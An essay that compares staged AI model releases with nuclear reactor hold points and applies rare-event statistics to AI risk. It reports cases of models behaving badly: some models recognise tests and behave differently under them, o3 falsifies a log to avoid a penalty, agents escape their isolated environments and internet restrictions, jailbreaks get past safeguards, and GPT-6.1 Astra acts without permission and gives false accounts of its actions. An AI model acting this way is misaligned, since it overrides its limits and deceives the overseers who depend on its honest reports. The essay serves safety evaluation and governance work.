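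A reactor's safety analysis gives engineers grounds for confidence before testing. AI companies have nothing comparable, and they would usually be wrong to assume that a model never gives harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested five small, openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its single likeliest answer, four of the five complied with at most 1.6 percent of the requests. The researchers then drew 10,000 random answers to every request, and the share for which Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6 percent to 74 percent. The experiment did not include the filters and monitoring that companies add to the larger models they sell, but it shows that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse every time.

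### When later users differ from early ones

A company usually picks its first users because it trusts them. Suppose that one tester in 10,000 tries to misuse the model, compared with one in 200 among the public, and that the safeguards fail against a tenth of attempts. A stage with 10,000 testers will have about one attempt and most likely no harmful events. The public launch to 10 million people will produce about 5,000 harmful events, more than the upper limit of 3,000 from the rule of three. The limit is too low because the rule assumes that later users resemble the earlier ones.

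*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies how much safety evidence carries over to a new setting, using the example of a self-driving vehicle that has completed 200 scenarios there without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier setting raised confidence in the vehicle's safety only from about 84 to 90 percent, and the gain levelled off. Even that gain depended on the new setting being easier, with adverse scenarios in 9 percent of cases instead of 14. AI companies usually move to a harder setting, from vetted users to unvetted ones.

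Attackers also learn from each other, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose one user in 100,000 can find a method that reliably defeats the safeguards. A group of 10,000 testers would have roughly a 10 percent chance of finding it, while about 100 people would find it among 10 million users. If even one of them posts it online, the number of harmful events depends on how many people read the post and how quickly the company blocks the method. Harm can therefore grow faster than the number of users, which the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N does not allow for.

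### Harm that comes to light late, and rare disasters

A count of zero may also mean that harm went unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If staff notice only one harmful event in ten, a clean record from 10,000 users provides only as much evidence as a fully monitored clean record from 1,000. The upper limit rises to 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 events among 10 million users. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests that drug reviewers test their conclusions by multiplying observed cases by up to ten to allow for under-reporting. Multiplying a count of zero changes nothing, so the correction has to be applied to the sample size.

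Fraud victims may need weeks to find out that they lost money, and longer to learn that an AI model was involved. Suppose harmful events occur evenly through a 14-day stage and the delay before each one comes to light is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days. On the last day, staff will know of roughly one event in five, so a stage may look clean only because it is too recent. If they wait another 30 days before judging it, they will know of roughly 70 percent.

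The size of harms matters as well as their number. Imagine a model that causes a $10,000 loss through one user in a million and a $1 billion loss through one in a billion. The smaller losses average one cent per user and the larger ones average one dollar, so 99 percent of the expected loss comes from the rarer event. A stage of 10,000 users has a one in 100,000 chance of including a user who causes the larger loss. With 100 million users, the chance is almost 10 percent. For harms this rare, the company has to learn what it can from tests of the model's abilities, because an early stage is very unlikely to contain an example.

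### Forecasting rare answers from a small sample

Researchers can learn more from a small sample by measuring how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this likelihood, which it calls the elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

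The method uses the queries with the highest probabilities, since these carry most of the risk. In theory, and roughly in practice, the quantity −ln(−ln p) for the worst query rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits this line to the ten highest values in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1 percent succeed at least once in a million answers, and the worst 0.1 percent at least once in 10,000. Written as a power of ten, the success rate's exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the straight-line trend continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then succeed about 0.2 percent of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

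Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the chance of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, but some misses were very large, and the average error was about a factor of 50. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

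The work has two limits that matter for staged deployment. The test queries and the later queries came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. The researchers also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries depends on the linear trend continuing beyond the range they checked. Owners of older reactors took a similar risk when they raised power beyond the range of the original startup tests.

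Measuring the probability of a one in 10,000 answer by brute force takes tens of thousands of attempts. Angell and colleagues instead alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a particular answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to what other people will type. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and devotes more of the samples to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare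 event.

### Predicting behaviour from past conversations

A company that already serves millions of people has a better sample of how people use its models than a small group of testers can provide. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had a new model write its own. They used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT releases.

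The researchers checked whether the method had predicted the direction of change for each type of disallowed content whose real rate rose or fell by at least half between releases. It was right in 12 of 13 cases, while a standard set of difficult prompts was right in 7, about what guessing would achieve. The method's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

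The method did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumes that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. Before seeing the results for the model GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their method would beat this forecast. The final analysis did not support the hypothesis, mainly because many of the rates had hardly changed. The method did better on behaviours that had changed, which are the ones a company most needs to know about, but nobody can tell in advance which those will be.

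The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and found that changes in what users asked mattered less. That is encouraging, because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict users. The finding applies only to ordinary ChatGPT traffic, because the forecasts left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

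The audit could miss rare behaviour. The researchers assumed that it would find any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. For them to be confident that a behaviour would appear that often, its true rate has to be about 3 in 100,000. A behaviour with a rate of 2 in 100,000 could therefore escape the audit and still occur 20,000 times in a billion replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

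Actions are harder to simulate than replies. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer service agents before customers meet them. The bank can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and these tests caught agents that failed to use their tools correctly. In the simulations, any tool that could change an account returns an invented response, so the side effects of real actions go untested. Nubank therefore still evaluates its agents on live customers, and this gap is a good reason to keep a small deployment stage even where simulation works well.

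### Models that can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real cases but only 0.1 percent of cases that it recognises as tests, and it recognises nine tests in ten. The measured rate will then be 0.19 percent, about a fifth of the true rate, and running more tests will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

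In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to measure how often a model reasons that it is being tested for misbehaviour. They studied o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, during a stage of training that improved its abilities and included no safety exercises. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the share of samples containing such reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in tests for misbehaviour. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability, although reasoning about scoring or oversight became more common in both kinds of test.

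In one test, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. During further training between the end of the ability training and release, the share of samples with reasoning about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI said it could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down the reasoning that gave it away.

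Newer models are generally better at recognising tests when asked directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records from tests and real use. Given one random record of each kind, a model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest. The study did not measure whether models act on this recognition without being asked. The paper also cites Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later.

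Staged deployment has an advantage over laboratory tests because early users bring real work. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own records, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of the real conversations. The advantage shrinks if the early users are mostly security researchers, because their requests are also tests.

Being tested does not change how a reactor core behaves. Its operators might act differently when they know which disturbance is coming, but engineers can trust that a core that passed a test will follow the same physics the next day.

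### Measurements that remain informative

A company can learn more from a small stage if it measures the steps that lead to harm, which are more common than harm itself. For misuse, the expected number of successful attempts is

users × attempts per user × share of attempts that get past the safeguards

Suppose 10,000 early users make 20 attempts at misuse, and a separate team of hired attackers gets past the safeguards in 10 of 1,000 tries. At the same rates, 10 million users would make 20,000 attempts, of which 200 would succeed. Allowing for chance in both counts, a cautious range is about 60 to 570 successes. If we knew only that none of the 10,000 early users had succeeded, the rule of three would give a range of 0 to 3,000.

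The narrower range assumes that new users attempt misuse about as often as the early ones did, and that the hired attackers are about as skilled as real ones. The company can check both assumptions as it grows. If attempts per user double between stages, the old forecast is wrong, and staff can see this well before anyone succeeds. To check the attackers' skill, the company can compare the methods that get through in real use with those the hired attackers found. It can also repeat the hired attacks regularly, because a measured safeguard failure rate goes out of date.

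Detection time is how long staff take to notice a harmful pattern, and rollback time is how long they take to restrict or withdraw access. Together they limit how much damage a newly discovered method can do. If a method causes 50 harmful events an hour, a company that needs seven days to notice it and one day to respond will see 9,600 events. A company that needs six hours to notice it and one hour to respond will see 350. A company can measure both times without waiting for real harm by having a colleague imitate an attack without warning the people on duty. Reactor crews similarly time how fast the control rods drop. In July 2026, OpenAI took about eight days to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and it would have been better to learn in a drill that detection could take that long.

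Detection time measured at a small stage can be misleadingly short, however, because the company may have one reviewer for every few alerts. Suppose that each day the monitoring system flags one user in 1,000 and a reviewer can investigate 100 cases. With 10,000 users, one reviewer can easily handle the 10 daily alerts. With 10 million, there are 10,000 alerts a day, and the company needs 100 reviewers or a growing queue will add days to the detection time. The company can predict this workload fairly well from a small stage, unlike the rate of rare disasters, so it can hire the reviewers before it admits the users.

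## Staged AI releases compared with reactor hold points

AI companies have released models to users in stages since at least 2019. Some of these releases look a lot like power ascension, in that the company paused after each step and reported what it saw. How close the match is depends on what the company limited and measured at each stage, whether it wrote down beforehand what result would be good enough to continue, who made the decision, and what could stop or undo the step.

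### GPT-2's four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. At first it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published the rest over nine months. The first version had 124 million parameters, or weights. OpenAI then released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

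Model size worked rather like reactor power, because it was a single number and OpenAI could measure how text quality generally rose with it. A simple detector could tell GPT-2's writing from human writing 88 percent of the time for the smallest version and 74 percent for the largest, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Partners at Cornell University showed people fake news stories chosen from the model's better attempts. People found stories from the 355-million version credible about 66 percent of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75 percent, much the same as for real New York Times articles. A follow-up study found that the last increase in size made less difference than the one before it, which is useful to know before releasing the largest version.

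But OpenAI had not set a limit on how credible the text could become, or how hard to detect, before it would stop. As the model grew, its text became more credible and harder to detect, as OpenAI had feared. The company went ahead partly because it had found little sign of misuse. Its staff watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and saw people talk about misusing GPT-2, but found no sign that anyone was building the tools to do so. They acknowledged that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe. The decision may well have been right, but OpenAI had no standard by which any result could have shown it to be wrong. Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, found it difficult to weigh the harms and benefits before publication and called for decision-making frameworks.

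OpenAI made each release decision itself, but others could make those decisions irrelevant by building similar models. Students at two universities independently replicated GPT-2. One student decided not to publish after talking to researchers, but another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI also could not take back a version once people had downloaded it.

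A company can also lose control of a hold through a leak, because a model's weights, unlike a reactor core, can be copied and run elsewhere without restrictions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022 by letting people use it on hosted computers. The weights leaked 12 days later.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. If companies decide instead, outside auditors might keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access to the next model. In 2026, companies still chose most of their early users themselves.

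### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 partners under Project Glasswing, limiting who could use the model but not its size. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare because the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

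Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. After several weeks of work with partners, software maintainers and the US government, Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its requirements.

The number of flaws found measures how much the model helps defenders, but it is a poor basis for widening access because a model that finds flaws quickly for defenders would find them quickly for attackers too. The share of flaws repaired would be a better measure, since the purpose was to give defenders a head start. The partners found more than 170 flaws a day. If maintainers repaired only 100 a day, the backlog would grow by about 500 a week, and every new partner would make it grow faster. An acceptance criterion could have been that the backlog had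 to be shrinking before the next group joined.

Mythos Preview also had no planned final stage. WaveSpeedAI quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not plan to make the model generally available, but eventually wanted users to have models of the same class "at scale". The next stage would therefore involve a different model, as GPT-2's stages did, whereas a reactor keeps the same core throughout power ascension. Evidence about the partners and the repair process would carry over to a successor fairly well, but evidence about the model's own behaviour might not.

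### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

The successor came a week later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic suspended both for all users.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company shut off access. The US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users'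 nationality, which it needed to do to enforce the limit, so it blocked all users.

Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. It reported that in its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. This is Anthropic's account of a decision that went against it, and the government may have had other information or concerns. Still, outsiders could repeat the comparison with weaker models.

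The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Access returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

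In this case a body outside the company stopped a deployment, reviewed evidence and allowed it to resume, much as a French regulator might at Flamanville. The rollback was fast and complete, but nobody had said beforehand what finding would trigger it. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past safeguards. If so, finding a jailbreak can't be the rule for stopping a deployment, because every release would end within days.

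Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some distance from anything dangerous. Reactor engineers leave a similar margin when they require control rods to drop faster than their accident calculations show is necessary. They can trace that margin to a calculation and express it in seconds, but nobody has a comparable unit for the distance between a harmless request and a harmful one.

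After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure and probably on the second. Such a scale would help in future cases, but it would become an acceptance criterion only once someone specified the score at which access stops.

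### GPT-6 Astra and its written threshold

OpenAI had a written threshold for GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, rates a model's cyber ability as Critical if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. The rating also applies if a model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

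On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that became known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

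Reactor engineers would approve of the second test, since a measurement that agrees with the prediction for the wrong reason does not confirm it. But the Critical threshold concerns how dangerous a model could be, much as a reactor's rated power determines how much protection the plant needs. Neither passing nor failing it shows that the protection works.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company gave two main figures, both comparisons with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

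| What OpenAI tested, without its usual cyber safeguards in the second case | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jailbreak attempts for cyber help that the model refused | 59 percent | 91.5 percent |
| Share of tests in which the model tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56 percent | 0 |

These are large improvements, but nobody outside the company can tell what figure would have stopped the release. A refusal rate of 91.5 percent means that 8.5 percent of attempts got past the model's training. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI adds classifiers and account monitoring for this reason, so the release depended on how well all the layers worked together. The zero is also uncertain, because by the rule of three, a hundred tests without an attempt would still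 be consistent with a true rate of up to 3 percent.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reached a less favourable result. It found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings could be true, because they come from different tests. But a company that designs its own test around an incident it has just studied is likely to find that its new model does better than the old one on that kind of incident, which is a good reason to have someone else choose some of the tests.

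OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra on 3 September. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also added monitors that can stop Astra while it works, similar to a reactor's automatic shutdown system. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then review the action and let the task continue, so the person who most wants the work finished decides whether to lift the hold. In the API, which businesses use to build on the model, the task simply stops.

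Stages also continue to change after a release. OpenAI's (2026) change log for the model's safety documentation records that on 22 September the company updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. That is the right way to change a test, because readers can compare the old and new results. A week later the company added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. This was arguably a step up in exposure, less than four weeks after launch, because an always-on agent has more autonomy than one that answers a request. Reactor staff would treat a comparable change as a new plateau with its own tests.

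### Pauses during training

The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so a hold applied only at release would have come too late. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

After the attack, OpenAI stopped work at several points.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
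|---|---|
| July | Paused runs of its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| After 20 September | Paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models when an agent got past its internet restrictions |

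Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is the stage at which OpenAI's agents had learned some of their bad habits. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, while the large run was on hold, the company did smaller training runs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI planned to scale up only afterwards. This plan is closer to low-power testing than anything in the public releases.

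OpenAI's conditions for moving to the next level were mostly about equipment. It required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by models, tighter limits on network access, and monitoring of every training run and test in which its more capable models used tools. It estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. These conditions are like a requirement that a reactor's emergency pumps work before fuel loading. The company also wanted more evidence that the models would behave as intended, but did not announce how much would be enough. It wrote the conditions after it had stopped, so it had the same difficulty as an engineer who sets a limit after seeing the measurement.

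One of the new rules did include specific times. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the work if they could not.

An incident tested the rule within five weeks. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, used a weakness in the system that looks up web addresses to reach a public chatbot. Mint reported that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The alert came well within the target and much sooner than in the July attack, which OpenAI took eight days to notice. If the alert was of the most serious kind, though, the pause came about two hours late. Without a published limit, two and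 a half hours would have been a respectable result. Because OpenAI had set a limit and missed it, it now has a reason to ask why people took so long.

OpenAI then paused most work with its strongest models until it had further safeguards. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, training of its most advanced models was still on hold at the end of September.

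In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks and tested new monitoring before restoring access. Staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had taken actions it shouldn't have, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. Repeating a failed test after a repair is standard practice at reactors. Such a retest shows that the company has dealt with the known problem but gives much less assurance about new ones.

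For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory "alignment-evaluation gate" before wider use inside the company. The gate has the form of a hold point, and its placement is sensible because employees' agents often have access to more sensitive systems than the public's do. Its strength will depend on which evaluation results would block wider use.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe, and gave false accounts of its actions, and it did so more than its predecessor.

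This is the best evidence that a company will hold back a finished model when the results are bad. The timing was commercially bad, because OpenAI's developer conference was the next day and Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news came out.

Mint's report also describes a trade-off behind the failure. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. GPT-6.1 Astra did better on this, but a more persistent agent is also more likely to push past a limit. If OpenAI had judged the model by one overall score, the gain in persistence could have hidden the loss in obedience. A separate limit for each property prevents this. Reactor crews likewise don't let good pump results make up for a slow control rod.

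The standard the model had to meet is less clear. OpenAI described it in words and compared the model with its predecessor. Requiring each model to behave at least as well as the last is simple and stops standards from slipping, but its value depends on how well the starting model behaved. The British result on GPT-6 Astra gives some reason to doubt that the starting model behaved well enough.

OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further, which corresponds to repairing a plant and retesting it. If the extra training rewards the model for doing well on the tests it failed, a later pass may show only that it has learned those tests, a problem reactors don't have. OpenAI would need new tests that were not used in the training, preferably ones that resemble ordinary work, because newer models are good at recognising evaluations.

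### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Each hold so far was a decision a company made at the time, but Anthropic once had a rule meant to bind it in advance. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have those safeguards ready before a model reached the next level. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", which is a little softer than people tend to remember.

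The policy was hard to follow even before anything forced a pause. Anthropic (2026) reports that it reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024 and found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work. The tests in one area had not been designed to give the early warning the policy called for, and Anthropic admitted that its methods could not yet make such predictions confidently. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

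The lack of predictions matters far more than the three-day delay, because a reactor's hold points work only when engineers can predict what should happen at the next step. A company that cannot predict when a model will cross a threshold may not find out until after it has happened.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. The company's safety goals are public but "not hard commitments". In exchange, Anthropic promised reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with some outside review. It also made commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its main competitors are doing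 the same.

Anthropic argues that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company loses the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Nuclear licensees in the same country don't face this problem because the regulator's rules apply to all of them.

The argument is strongest when applied to a long pause, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen. OpenAI's experience over the summer is evidence against applying it to short ones. The company stopped part of its training for two weeks in the middle of a race, held its largest run for longer, and still released a leading model in early September. A developer seems able to pause for a few weeks and stay competitive, and most reactor holds last only days. A pledge limited to short, defined stops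 might have survived the objection.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but every company has that freedom. The old pledge required work to stop if a safeguard was missing, whereas under the new policy work continues unless somebody at Anthropic decides to stop it. That person will have to argue for stopping against colleagues who have a launch date.

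The recommendations in version 3.0 also replace fixed levels with arguments. A developer should make a "strong argument" that, for example, its models will not carry out sabotage. This is close to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines in terms of deployment in a given context. Arguments suit a field where nobody knows the right numbers yet. But someone has to judge them, and Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's. It thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. The events of July and September happened before deployment, so an argument about deployment alone would not have covered them.

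### The parts of a hold point that are usually missing

In most of these cases the company could define a stage, and in most it could go back. The cases usually lack both a limit written down before the result was known and a decision by someone who does not gain from going ahead.

| Case | What defined the stage | Limit written before the result | Who allowed the next step | What could halt or reverse it |
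|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor hold point | Power level | Yes | Regulator in France and Finland; usually the company in the US | Operators lower the power or shut down |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Size of the model | No | OpenAI | OpenAI could withhold the next version but not recall the last |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Approved partners | Entry requirements for partners only | Anthropic, after working with the US government | Anthropic could withdraw access |
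| Fable 5, 2026 | Public access with strong safeguards | No agreed limit on jailbreaks | Anthropic at launch; US government after the suspension | Government order, which led to a full suspension in three days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Access to advanced cyber functions | For the model's ability, but only in general terms for its safeguards | OpenAI | Monitors stop single tasks; OpenAI could withdraw access |
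| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Scale of training and access to tools | Time limits for alerts; most other conditions came after the stop | OpenAI | OpenAI stops the run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No public stage | A "bar" that OpenAI described in words | OpenAI, which refused | OpenAI never released the model |
| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to 2026 | Level of capability | Yes, though hard to measure | Anthropic | Anthropic could rewrite the policy, and did |
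| Usually present in the AI cases? | Yes | No | Rarely anyone outside the company | Yes, unless the weights are public |

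## How hold points for AI deployment could be designed

A workable scheme for AI needs limits set in advance and a decision-maker who doesn't profit from going ahead. Reactor licensees have routines that could serve as a starting point, but each relies on something an AI company may not have.

### Reactor practices and where they break

Acceptance criteria for AI hold points could be fixed beforehand. A reactor's criteria come from its safety analysis, which has no equivalent for AI models. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that regulators instead set the chance of catastrophe they are willing to accept and require developers to show that they stay below it. Its examples include 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

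No trial could verify that the chance of a catastrophe is as low as, say, 1 in 100,000. Somebody has to translate that figure into things a company can count, such as how often hired attackers get past the safeguards, and there is no accepted method for this. Until one exists, the criteria will be partly negotiated. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If so, the company should propose its numbers, and the regulator should accept or reject them before the stage begins.

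*Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for an American AI regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft certification, would have companies predict a model's test scores at several points during training, each with a tolerance range. A company that predicts too low risks a pause in training, and one that predicts too high has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

Suppose a company predicts that its model will score 40 percent on a hacking test, give or take 5 points, and the model scores 60. The company has misunderstood its model, and safeguards chosen for a weaker one may not be enough. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who made a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger: a fault that nobody fully understands may be worse next time, even if it has done no harm so far. Prediction is weakest for abilities that appear suddenly, because extrapolating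 from test scores may not predict them. A company could also ask for a range so wide that almost any score would fit.

*Certified Safe* recommends having safeguards in place before training starts, and making them strong enough for a somewhat more capable model than the company expects. In deployment, staff would test each safeguard by attacking it before opening a stage that depends on it. They can try to break out of the isolated computing environment before any model runs there, and then plant fake misbehaviour to check whether the monitor detects it. But staff can test only for problems they have thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment through weaknesses that the company had not found.

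An AI company could demonstrate that it can shut down a model by withdrawing access from a small group of real users and measuring how long that takes, much as reactor operators time their control rods. Anderljung and colleagues advise developers to keep the legal and technical ability to roll back a model at short notice, and to avoid uses in which a sudden rollback would itself be dangerous. For example, suddenly withdrawing a model that a hospital relied on to monitor its patients could endanger them.

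A withdrawn model also has lasting effects, much as a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. Code the model wrote stays in customers' software, and an agent may have opened accounts on other companies' systems. A good drill would include finding and closing those accounts.

Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers repeat a short risk assessment before any large update, and about every three months even without one, because users keep finding ways to get more out of an unchanged model. They don't define "large", which matters for a product that changes every few weeks.

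By default, a reactor stays at its present power unless someone acts. An AI company can copy this with software limits on accounts, tools and running time that stay in force until a named person changes them. *Taking control* (2023) objects that company policies built around tests for dangerous abilities instead let development continue by default until the danger is already there.

Staying at one stage is less safe for an AI model than for a reactor, because attackers keep learning even when the number of users stays the same. Permission for each stage should therefore expire on a set date, after which the company would have to show that the model still meets the stage's criteria or go back a stage.

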